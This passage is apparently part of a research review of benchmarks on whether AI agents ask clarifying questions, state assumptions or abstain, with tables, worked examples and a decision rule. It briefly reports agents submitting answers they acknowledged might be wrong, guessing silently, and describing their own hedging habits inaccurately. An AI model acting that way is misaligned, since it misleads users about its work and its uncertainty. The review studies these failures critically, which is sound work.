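- In the full condition, the agent received the original report and the developers' comments on it, and could not ask questions.
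- In the incomplete condition, it received only a short summary by GPT-4o, which had instructions to leave out the details needed for a solution. It again could not ask.
- In the interactive condition, it received the summary and could question a simulated user who had the full report, the comments and a list of the files to change.

The agent learned from the interactive prompt that the user had hidden details and that it should ask for them. This comparison therefore measures how much the answers help, not whether an agent asks when it needs to.

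All six models solved more issues with answers than without, but fewer than with the full report. The largest relative gain was 74%, which would take a model from solving 20% of issues to about 35%.

Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score in the full condition, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages are shares of the full score, although the paper at one point describes them as the share of the loss that asking recovered. For example, a model that solves 50% of issues with the full report, 30% with the summary and 40% with answers has reached 80% of its full score but recovered only half of what it lost.

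The figures for the newest models are also uncertain. In the text, Qwen 3 Coder solves 46% of tasks when given answers and Claude Sonnet 4 solves 41.8%, but a more detailed table implies about 55% and 62%. All six models date from 2024 or 2025.

Pu and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on the 285 incomplete tasks in LHAW. In trial runs without a user, agents always failed on 121 of these tasks (outcome-critical), had mixed results on 94 (divergent) and reliably filled in the missing information on 70 (benign).

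The table shows results for the 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents choose among many tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Complete prompt | Incomplete prompt | Incomplete prompt, with a user | Runs with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
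| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

(Another table in the paper implies 77% for Gemini 3 Pro with a user.)

Nearly all of the improvement from asking came on outcome-critical tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70% and GPT-5.2 from 14% to 76%. Benign tasks left little room for improvement, and GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, although that is a difference of only two tasks.

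Asking restored much less performance in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company where tasks have many steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 79% of runs, but its success rate rose by only 5.9 percentage points. Agents also struggled with these tasks when the prompts were complete, so a good answer often resolved only one of several difficulties.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 69% without a user and 91% with one. Part of that gain may come from how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. Without a user, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical tasks and all of the other 69, as one would expect if they had sorted the tasks using GPT-5.2's own runs. In that case, another try at the tasks it had failed would have produced some gain by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same outcome-critical tasks without a user.

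In LHAW, answers about missing constraints raised success on MCP-Atlas by 29 to 45 points, depending on the model. AM-Bench estimated a gain of about 3 points for missing constraints. The two results are compatible because LHAW's constraints include thresholds and filters that an agent may notice it needs, and LHAW excludes many prompts that still make sense without the constraint. On SWE-Bench Pro, being able to ask helped GPT-5.2 when a constraint was missing, but the other three models did 6 to 8 points worse.

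### What each question buys

The last column of the table divides the gain in percentage points by the number of questions across all runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this is

32 ÷ 186 ≈ 0.17.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

A model that rarely asks can score high on gain per question even if its total gain is small. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in TheAgentCompany, at 0.24, but its total gain there was 4.8 points, or about four tasks.

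Extra questions also help less. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was either a busy executive or a supervisor waiting to answer. With the executive, it asked 124 questions and its score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. With the supervisor, it asked 266 questions and the score rose by 25.6 points. The model gained about 0.13 points per question with the executive, and the 142 additional questions it asked the supervisor added about 0.06 points each.

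### Do agents ask at the right moment?

When not instructed to ask questions, the models in Ambig-SWE almost never did, even when the summary they were given left out most of the report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then gave each model either the full report or the summary, and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. An agent should ask questions when it has only the summary and proceed without asking when it has the full report.

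This table shows the results with the strongest encouragement, which told agents that their success depended on having all the relevant details.

| Model | Correct decisions | Asked about a full report | Did not ask about a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 93% | 6% |
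| DeepSeek-V2 | 51% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 0% | 100% |

A model that always asks or never asks scores 50%. Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen about nothing, so neither distinguished the two kinds of report. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89%, the same as in the first experiment, but the two results are separate.

Even Claude Sonnet 4's behavior depended on the prompt. When the prompt only invited questions if something was unclear, the model failed to ask about 44% of the summaries. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with moderate encouragement, making the right decision 84% of the time.

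These gaps should have been easy to spot, because the summaries had lost the error messages and pieces of code that real vague reports more often include. However, the count covers only the first three turns, so it misses agents that explore the code for longer before asking a good question.

### Gaps that appear during the work

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* tests whether agents ask about problems they discover only after starting. It has 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. Each task contains three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. In one query, the agent must count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick".

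An agent that reads only the request will miss most of these blockers. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the blockers when it had only the task text, and 61% when it could also access the database.

The benchmark scores questions in two ways. Blocker recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and question precision is the share of its questions that address a blocker. Ask-F1 combines them:

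Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the student has left out four things: the column names, the ban on pandas, the period to cover and how to treat returned items. An agent asks five questions, of which one is about the columns, one is about libraries and three are irrelevant. Its recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, its precision is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and its Ask-F1 is

2 × 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.44.

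An agent that asked 50 questions to find all four would have perfect recall but an Ask-F1 of only 0.15.

The researchers ran four models in a harness called SWE-Agent. Again, a task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeds.

| Task and model | Solved with complete information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
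| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

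The GPT models asked few questions, and about half were useful. Gemini found many more of the blockers in the database tasks, but about two thirds of its questions there were irrelevant.

The fall in solved tasks is so steep partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass and gets no credit for resolving most of them. If an agent had a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, and finding one didn't change its chance of finding the others, it would find all four in 0.61⁴ ≈ 14% of attempts. With three attempts, it would succeed at least once on about 36% of tasks, close to Claude's 39.3%. GPT-5.4 solved far more than this calculation predicts, so the blockers it found must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

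The paper also concludes that Claude detects uncertainty but doesn't act on it. Its main evidence is a group of 20 failed database runs in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or submitted something it had reason to think was wrong. In nine of them, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. However, it couldn't ask questions in those runs. In a similar group of 20 where it could ask, it did the same in eight, which is better evidence but a very small sample.

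HiL-Bench is also of limited help with rules like the ban on pandas, because it excludes any blocker that no reasonable engineer would think to consider. A ban on an ordinary library could easily be such a blocker.

### Different ranges and different harnesses

Across both kinds of task, the four models in the HiL-Bench paper's table, all run in SWE-Agent, scored 75 to 89% with complete information and 4 to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. *HiL-Dynamics*, a blog post published in May (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), summarises the SWE-Agent results as 80 to 90% and at most around 30%, respectively, but doesn't list the models behind those figures. The post also describes SWE-Agent runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which may account for the higher maximum.

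In new experiments, Trinh and colleagues tested agents in harnesses in everyday use. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 7% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 3%. Both harnesses had a tool for asking the user questions, but the agents seldom used it. Trinh and colleagues suggest that some harnesses discourage questions once the agent has begun to implement its plan.

Adding instructions and a second tool for asking questions raised the best results to 53% for Codex and 15% for Claude Code. Codex improved most with an instruction that it must ask or fail, which raised its average from 0.5 to 4.7 questions. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code.

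Every task in HiL-Bench has something to ask about, so an instruction to ask is always appropriate there. A user whose prompt is complete would probably find the same instruction annoying.

### Training an agent to ask

The HiL-Bench researchers also trained Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, by rewarding good questions. It earned 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end it also earned the share of blockers it had found. The agent in the student example would have received

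2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 + 2 ÷ 4 = 0.8.

They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds.

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after training on the same kind of task | Ask-F1 after training on the other kind | Solved before | Solved after training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 46% | 30% | 11% | 24% |
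| Software | 4% | 21% | 12% | 1% | 7% |

The improvement on the other kind of task suggests that the model learned something more general than facts about databases. But it solved only about four more of the 30 database tasks and two more of the 30 software tasks. The same simulated user judged the questions in training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what kind of question that user accepts. Every training task also contained blockers, so the model had little chance to learn when no question is needed.

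### Do agents use the replies?

An agent can ask a good question, get a good answer and still do the wrong thing. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, received their names, and then searched the whole project for them anyway. In LHAW, a judge model examined runs in which agents had asked a question and found that the agents misinterpreted the reply in 8 to 30% of those runs. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate.

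*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured obtaining a requirement separately from implementing it. In each of 480 tasks, an agent had to build a whole program from a short, vague request. It could ask up to 16 questions, which a simulated user answered from a prepared list of requirements. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most test cases, 38.2%. GPT-5.5 obtained more of the hidden requirements, but its pass rate was about one percentage point lower.

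On 50 of the tasks, Peng and colleagues put all the prepared answers into the prompt at the start, so the agents had no need to ask. Four of the six models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5, still did worse than with a complete, organised specification. Missing information probably doesn't explain the difference, because a check using GPT-5.5 had found that the vague request and the answers together matched the specification. These four models seem to have had trouble combining scattered answers into one design.

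Allowing more questions showed the same gap between obtaining and implementing. These are the results for GLM-5.1 on the 50 tasks:

| Questions allowed | Hidden requirements obtained | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.9% | 22.9% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 37.4% |
| 24 | 71.4% | 34.4% |

Increasing the number of questions from 8 to 16 helped a great deal. With 24 questions, the agent gathered more requirements, but its test score fell by 3 points. On 50 tasks, that drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra answers helped.

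Putting some example tests in the agent's folder as files it could run produced a bigger improvement, even though the agent could already get the same examples by asking. With the files, GLM-5.1 passed 61.8% of test cases instead of 37.4%, despite obtaining slightly fewer requirements. Running the tests let it find and fix its own mistakes. The files also showed exactly how the tests would call the program, so part of the gain may come from getting the format right.

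This suggests that the student can help the agent by telling it about the ban on pandas, but giving it the script that rejects `import pandas` may help more. The agent could then check its code even if it had forgotten her answer when writing it.

The harness affects this step as well. GPT-5.5 obtained more requirements in OpenHands than in Claude Code, but passed 21.8 points fewer test cases.

### How far do simulated users resemble people?

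In all of these experiments, simulated users answered the agents. They replied at once, had the correct information and didn't change their minds. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may be more cooperative than real ones.

The simulated user may also have known more than a real user would. It had a list of the files that needed to change, which people who report bugs often don't know. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of issues when it obtained those locations and 38% when it didn't. The two groups contained different issues, so the locations may not explain all of that difference, but they probably made the answers more useful than a typical user's.

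In other ways, the simulated users were less helpful than people. The one in HiL-Bench gave information about at most one blocker at a time and replied "irrelevant question" to anything it couldn't match to a blocker, including questions it classified as too broad. A person who was asked "Is there anything else I should know?" might well mention the ban on pandas. The program that matched questions to blockers also missed 9% of the relevant questions in a check against human labels.

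The choice of model for the simulated user can also change the results. When Peng and colleagues tried three models in that role, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite revealed the most requirements, but the agents that questioned it passed the fewest tests.

Real users may answer only some of what an agent asks. Pu and colleagues found that agents often packed several questions into one message. A simulated user can answer them all, but students in *EduWild* who were asked several questions often answered at most one. *ClarifyMT-Bench* included simulated users who gave vague or false replies, but its conversations lasted only two or three turns and were not followed by a long task.

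A wrong answer could do more damage in a long task than no answer, because the agent may build hours of work on it. A late answer can also cause problems. If the student has gone to bed when the agent asks about her column names, the agent can wait until morning, work on something that doesn't depend on the answer, or guess. Pu and colleagues list this delay as a drawback of asking, but they didn't measure it.

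## Do models signal uncertainty when they do not ask?

Models signal uncertainty, but not reliably. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on everyday tasks such as limiting a child's screen time. When a fact was missing, the 14 models in their main comparison carried on and flagged an assumption or uncertainty in an average of 35.5% of cases. A model may also express doubt about its facts when the real problem is that it doesn't know what the user wants.

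### Doubt about facts and doubt about the task

Suppose the student has now told the model her column names, and its function depends on this line:

```python
df.groupby("month")["net_total"].sum()
```

The model has good reason to be sure that this code adds up the sales for each month. If she asks how confident it is in the code, it can honestly answer "99%". Her course will still reject the function because it uses pandas, and she cannot tell that from the model's confidence in the code.

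*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes failures to abstain as answers to a different question from the one the user meant. For example, a model asked about a matter of taste may answer as if asked about public opinion. Similarly, the pandas function is a correct answer to "Summarise the sales with any library you like", but that isn't what the student needed.

### How often models hold back

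The largest test of whether models hold back is by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some of these have an underspecified context, meaning that the accompanying text lacks a needed detail. Others have an underspecified intent, such as "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?", which doesn't name a team. (Qwen2.5 32B asked which team the user meant.)

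They count any reply that avoids a direct answer as abstention, including a caveat or a clarifying question, so the scores can't separate a useful stated assumption from a vague hedge. The main score is recall, which measures how often the model abstains on questions that call for it.

Average recall ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.69 on underspecified context and 0.82 on underspecified intent, compared with 0.53 on questions with a false premise. Recall varied widely between the datasets behind these averages, and was almost zero on MediQ, a set of incomplete medical cases.

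Models again seem to do better when the gap is obvious. For one dataset, the researchers took school mathematics problems and deleted everything before the final question. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of these and OpenAI's o1 on 95%. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study, tested models on questions with a missing premise and found abstention rates of only 18.6 to 41.4%. The paper calls these frontier models, but the range probably includes a small model, because the lowest figure matches the score of a 14-billion-parameter model before the paper trains it.

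Training a model to reason at length made abstention worse in both of the direct comparisons in AbstentionBench.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B, a reasoning model made from it | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B, a reasoning model made from it | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

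Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop in recall of 24%, which appears from the table to mean 24 percentage points. The two models lost 39% and 30% of their original recall. This loss may not be inevitable, since o1 also reasons at length and did as well as Llama 3.3. The two models' drops are large, but small differences between models mean little because Llama 3.1 8B, the judge that labelled the replies, agreed with people 88% of the time.

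Newer models show the same pattern. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on samples from AbstentionBench and QuestBench. Every reasoning model did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The versions without reasoning training did better at abstaining than at answering.

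The reasoning models also abstained less accurately than 83 people who saw some of the same kinds of question. The comparison favours the people, because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to raise the problem in their own words. The researchers also excluded a third of the original 126 participants for failing an attention check.

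Models sometimes express doubt in their reasoning but leave it out of the answer the user sees. The judge in AbstentionBench found more expressions of uncertainty when it read the reasoning as well as the answer. Some of these may be habit, since the training of the model s1.1 encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

Gu and colleagues measured the loss more directly, in two models that they had trained on problems with missing premises. The reasoning of Qwen3-30B recognised the gap in 77.8% of cases, but the model abstained in only 63.6%. At least 18% of the cases it recognised therefore ended in an ordinary answer, because

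1 − 63.6 ÷ 77.8 ≈ 0.18.

The figure for the other model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, is almost the same.

### How often models state their assumptions

A stated assumption can be more useful than abstention, because the user gets an answer as well as a chance to correct it. Song and colleagues measured something close to this. Their agents attempted 86 tasks three times each, with a simulated user available for questions. A judge model then found the first missing fact that could have changed the result and classified how the agent dealt with it. An agent could:

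- ask and wait for the reply
- ask but answer anyway
- carry on with a flagged assumption
- carry on with an unflagged assumption
- leave out the part that depended on the fact.

The 35.5% refers to flagged assumptions. The other 64.5% includes the cases in which agents asked, so it isn't all silent guessing. The flagged category also covers placeholders and general admissions of uncertainty, so the share with a clearly stated assumption may be lower than 35.5%.

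Most GPT and Claude models tended to flag their assumptions, apart from some of the smaller ones. Qwen and Google's models more often left their assumptions unstated. The researchers give the example of someone who relies on public transport, books accommodation based on a travel plan, and then finds that the plan assumes a car.

The labels are rough. Across all 23 behaviours in the study, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 84% of the time, but any two annotators agreed only 63% of the time.

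Asking a model beforehand how it behaves isn't a reliable substitute for observing it. Given a list of options, the models chose flagging assumptions as their typical behaviour 62.1% of the time. In every trial, every model also described itself as usually qualifying its conclusions, but the models did so in only 31.3% of observed cases.

Models can also leave a doubt unstated when the user could still act on it, as most agents did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment on duplicate records.

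### Measuring doubt about intent

To measure doubt about intent, researchers can fill the gap in a prompt in several ways and see how much the answer changes. Let *x* be the prompt, *C* a completed version of it and *Y* the result. The entropy *H* measures how spread out the possible results are. It is 0 if one result is certain and 1 bit if two are equally likely. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

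H(Y|x) = I(Y;C|x) + E[H(Y|x,C)].

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once the missing context is supplied. The term I(Y;C|x) is the part that disappears once it is clear which completed version the user meant, so it measures uncertainty about the user's intent.

Suppose the student's shop sold £1,000 of goods in January and customers returned £100 of them. The prompt doesn't say whether to subtract returns, and the model considers both rules equally likely. One rule gives £900 and the other £1,000, so

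H(Y|x) = −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit.

Under either rule the total is certain, which makes the last term 0. The whole bit comes from the missing rule:

1 = 1 + 0.

Now suppose the prompt states the rule, but the model can't remember whether a certain function skips the last row of a file, and the two possibilities give different totals. If it considers them equally likely, the total is again 1 bit, but the split is

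1 = 0 + 1.

A question to the student wouldn't help here, but running the code would.

Real cases can mix the two. If the model has a 90% chance of calculating the right total under either returns rule, and otherwise gives the other total, its average uncertainty after learning the rule is 0.47 bits. The missing rule accounts for the remaining 0.53 bits. The spread of the model's answers is 1 bit in all three cases, so the spread alone doesn't show whether to ask the user or check the work.

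### Disagreement as a reason to ask

In practice, it's simpler to look for disagreement without splitting it. For example, ClarifyGPT, a 2023 method for programming tasks, has a model write several programs for the same request and runs them all on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the method treats the request as ambiguous, shows the model the competing programs and has it write a question to resolve the difference.

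The request "Return the unique elements in a list," for example, does not state an order. On the input [3, 1, 3], a program that sorts its results returns [1, 3], and one that keeps the original order returns [3, 1]. This difference suggests a useful question about which order the user wants. But a bug in one program would also make the outputs differ, and the user would then get a question about a request that was already clear.

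Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, apply the idea to general requests and use five different models. Each model answers the request, and a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose three models give the student monthly totals and two give totals for each product. CLAIM uses natural logarithms, so the entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67.

The method then tests possible clarifying questions with simulated replies. If a question about the grouping gets the reply "by month" and all five models then agree, the entropy falls to 0, a gain of 0.67. If the models are still split three to two after a question about the currency, the gain is 0. CLAIM keeps the question with the largest gain.

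A request counts as unclear if its entropy is at least 0.45. The smallest possible disagreement among five models, four against one, gives an entropy of about 0.50, so the threshold flags any request on which the models don't all agree.

Yang and colleagues combine entropy with another model's judgment of whether the request is missing anything important. If the two signals conflict, a further model decides. They conflicted on 52% of the 10,000 training requests, about as often as two random yes-or-no guesses would, so many of the labels depended on the further model's decision.

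The researchers used these labels to train Llama 3.1 8B to decide, without the other models, whether a request needs clarification. The table shows how often it decided correctly.

| Test set | Requests that need clarification | Llama 3.1 8B before training | CLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test, synthetic requests | 61.90% | 61.35% | 81.85% |
| IN3, vague instructions for agents | 87.96% | 78.70% | 87.04% |
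| CLAMBER, general requests | 50.00% | 54.87% | 65.18% |

The first column of figures also gives the score of a model that always asks. CLAIM does much better than such a model on ClariLM-test and somewhat better on CLAMBER. On IN3, which has only 108 requests, it gets one fewer request right.

Entropy was more useful for choosing a question than for deciding whether to ask one. A version trained only on the entropy labels scored 48.59% on CLAMBER, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. But on ClariLM-test, choosing questions by how much they reduced entropy raised the share that addressed the right missing detail from 43% to 55%.

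### When every sample makes the same guess

These methods fail when every sample makes the same wrong assumption. If a model writes ten programs for the student and all ten import pandas, their outputs agree and nothing triggers a question. Similarly, if the model never generates a version of the prompt that forbids pandas, the formula gives I(Y;C|x) = 0 for that rule. It measures how much the model's guesses vary, which can be very different from how much what users want varies.

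Yang and colleagues show how serious this can be. They compared repeated sampling from one model with single answers from five models.

| Share of requests | IN3 | ClariLM-test | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged with one model | 34.26% | 53.85% | 31.01% |
| Flagged with five models | 73.15% | 77.80% | 61.09% |
| In need of clarification | 87.96% | 61.90% | 50.00% |

On IN3, even if every flag was correct, one model missed at least

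(87.96 − 34.26) ÷ 87.96 ≈ 61%

of the requests that needed clarification. With five models, the minimum falls to 17%. They suspect that a single model keeps returning to the same reading when it has a strong prior expectation, even if its settings encourage variety. Five models also raise more false alarms. On the other two test sets, they flagged more requests than needed clarification.

Comparing solutions from different models won't help if the models share an assumption. In DevIntent, Claude's passing solutions to a problem nearly always either all broke a hidden rule or all followed it, and GPT-4.1 also broke the rules that Claude consistently broke. Solutions that break the same rule can still produce different outputs, but when their outputs are identical, a check like ClarifyGPT's detects nothing.

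A finer measure of spread helps only a little. Yu and colleagues tested whether the variety in ten sampled replies separates ambiguous everyday prompts from clear ones. Semantic entropy, which groups replies by meaning as CLAIM does, was reliably higher for ambiguous prompts in only two of five small models. A version of EigenScore was reliably higher in all five. It represents the meaning of each reply as a list of numbers and calculates how widely those lists are scattered.

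That result compares averages over about 870 prompts of each kind, and the differences are small, between 0.13 and 0.31 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen ambiguous prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen clear one only 54 to 59% of the time. That makes the score too weak a signal for deciding whether to ask a particular user for clarification, though the noisy labels in this dataset may hide a stronger relationship.

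### Do users notice?

A hedge or a stated assumption helps only if the user notices it and knows what to do about it. AbstentionBench and AGENTHABIT score the text of a reply, so their results don't show whether the reply led anyone to a better decision.

Three experts and a group of ordinary users compared CLAIM's replies with those of other models, using 100 requests per model. They preferred CLAIM's replies more often than those of most other models. The advantage was smaller against the larger models, which often asked a reasonable question too. But the judges were comparing replies to other people's requests and didn't have to act on the answers.

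In the old Python conversations collected by O'Brien and colleagues, the users who were more likely to receive a plain statement didn't repeat their mistaken request in a later conversation, which hints that users understand plain statements. But those users wanted pictures and the others wanted web pages read, so the wording may not explain the difference between the groups.

What the user knows must also matter. The student would immediately recognise "I have assumed that you can use pandas" as a mistake. But if the model writes "I have subtracted returned items" and she does not know how the shop treats returns, she may read the sentence carefully and still accept the wrong total.

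## When is asking better than assuming?

A model should ask when the loss a question is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of asking it. Let *p* be the chance that the model's default guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *q* the chance that the user's answer prevents that loss, and *c* the cost of the question. The model should ask when

p × L × q > c.

This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information.

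### Working out whether to ask

Suppose the model is about to use pandas in the student's function. If her course forbids it, she'll need 20 minutes to get a new version, check it and submit it again. Answering a question about libraries would take her 2 minutes. Assume for now that her answer is certain to prevent the loss, so *q* is 1.

| Chance that the course forbids pandas | Expected loss from guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
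|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 × 20 = 6 minutes | 2 minutes | Ask |
| 5% | 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute | 2 minutes | Guess |

The two choices are equally good when the chance is 2 ÷ 20 = 10%.

The student's course is unknown to the model, so *p* has to be an estimate across everyone who might send her sentence. If 100 people send it and 5 of them have the ban, asking them all takes 200 minutes and saves 100. If 30 have the ban, asking still takes 200 minutes but saves 600. Words such as "for my assignment" should raise the estimate.

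Asking may not prevent the loss, because the student might not remember the rule or the model might import pandas anyway. If *q* is the chance that asking prevents the loss when there is a ban, and the chance of a ban is 30%, the question saves an average of 6 × *q* minutes. It's therefore worth asking only if *q* is more than one in three.

An irreversible action changes the result completely. Suppose the course accepts only one submission, so a wrong guess costs the student her mark, and she would give up ten hours to avoid that. *L* is now 600 minutes. Even with a 5% chance of a ban, the expected loss is

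0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes,

which is 15 times the cost of asking. The break-even chance falls to 2 ÷ 600, or about 0.3%. No model can estimate a chance that small with any accuracy, especially if all its guesses share the same assumption. For actions such as permanently deleting files, a fixed habit of checking first is therefore safer than a fresh calculation each time.

When the work is easy to redo, a stated assumption can beat both a question and a silent guess. Say the student needs 10 seconds to read "I have assumed that you can use pandas" and 3 minutes to get a new version if that's wrong. With a 30% chance of a ban, the expected cost is

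0.17 + 0.30 × 3 ≈ 1.1 minutes,

compared with 2 minutes for a question and 6 for a silent guess. This works only if she notices the sentence before she submits the function.

### Objections to frequent questions

The 2 minutes above don't include the time the student needs to get back to her work after the interruption, or the delay if she is away when the agent asks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* that repeated requests for clarification increase the mental effort of working with an assistant. Irrelevant questions also take time. If only half of an agent's questions are relevant, as was roughly true of several agents in *HiL-Bench*, the student spends 4 minutes for each relevant question instead of 2.

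But at a 30% chance of a ban, even a 4-minute question is worth asking. The objection is a reason to ask fewer and better questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* similarly suggests instructing the model to respond to ambiguous requests by asking at most three precise questions or giving two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions.

Some users don't know the answer. If the student can't say how the shop treats returned items, *q* is low and the question mainly causes delay. But she could ask the shop, and she may not realise she needs to until the model raises the issue. The model could also give two labelled totals, one with returns subtracted and one without. People sometimes recognise a wrong result more easily than they can describe the right one, so a quick draft may draw more information from them than a question.

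It's also annoying to be asked for something the model could have looked up, such as the column names in a file it can open. But looking can break a rule, as it often did in AM-Bench. So an agent should look first where it clearly has permission, then ask about whatever is still unclear and important.

### How people handle unclear instructions

People often act first and check afterwards. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations between pairs of people building structures in the video game Minecraft. The architect could see the target structure but couldn't place blocks. The builder placed them by following the architect's instructions.

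The conversations contained 182 clarification questions. The builders asked about missing details of the task, such as "what color blocks?" They also often placed the blocks and then asked "like that?", which none of the models in the study did. Hardly any questions were about ambiguous wording. Sixteen phrases, such as "the red end", could refer to more than one object, and the builders asked about none of them.

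Much of the ambiguity didn't matter. When an architect said "that's perfect", the builder didn't need to know exactly what "that" meant. But guessing sometimes wasted effort. One architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder went ahead without asking and later had to make extensive changes. Given the same conversation, a model asked whether the architect wanted a mirror image.

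Llama 3.3 70B asked about five of the 16 ambiguous phrases, and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 asked about three. The builder's prompt told the models they must ask if an instruction might be unclear, so these results don't show that models are naturally more careful than people. Madge and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models ask more, but the model that asked most was also by far the largest, and the counts are very small.

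The builders' behaviour fits the decision rule because a misplaced block is easy to remove, and an architect who sees the mistake can correct it at once. A human programmer might similarly choose one meaning of "summarises", show the student a table and ask "like this?" Acting on a guess would be reckless with a payment or a deletion, which is harder to undo.

### What an agent can infer

Users expect an agent to work out some requirements without asking. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents could do this in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. The agent could inspect and change things on the phone, but it couldn't ask the user anything. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter ruled out questions because interruptions are unwelcome in many background tasks.

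In one scenario, two colleagues want to share a pair of AirPods to listen to a podcast. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to switch the phone from stereo to mono so that each earbud plays both sound channels. It also has to correct a balance setting that favours the right ear and restart the podcast, which pauses when the phone changes to mono. The agent can discover all of this from the phone. Asking might not have helped, since many users wouldn't know that these settings matter.

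Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone by following written rules, and GPT-5.2 graded each run against a list of requirements. An agent passed a scenario only if it met every requirement. The last column covers the 56 scenarios with a risk of severe and irreversible harm, such as deleting files that have no backup.

| Model | Scenarios passed | Average share of requirements met | High-risk scenarios passed |
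|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% | 58.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5% | 49.4% | 19.6% |

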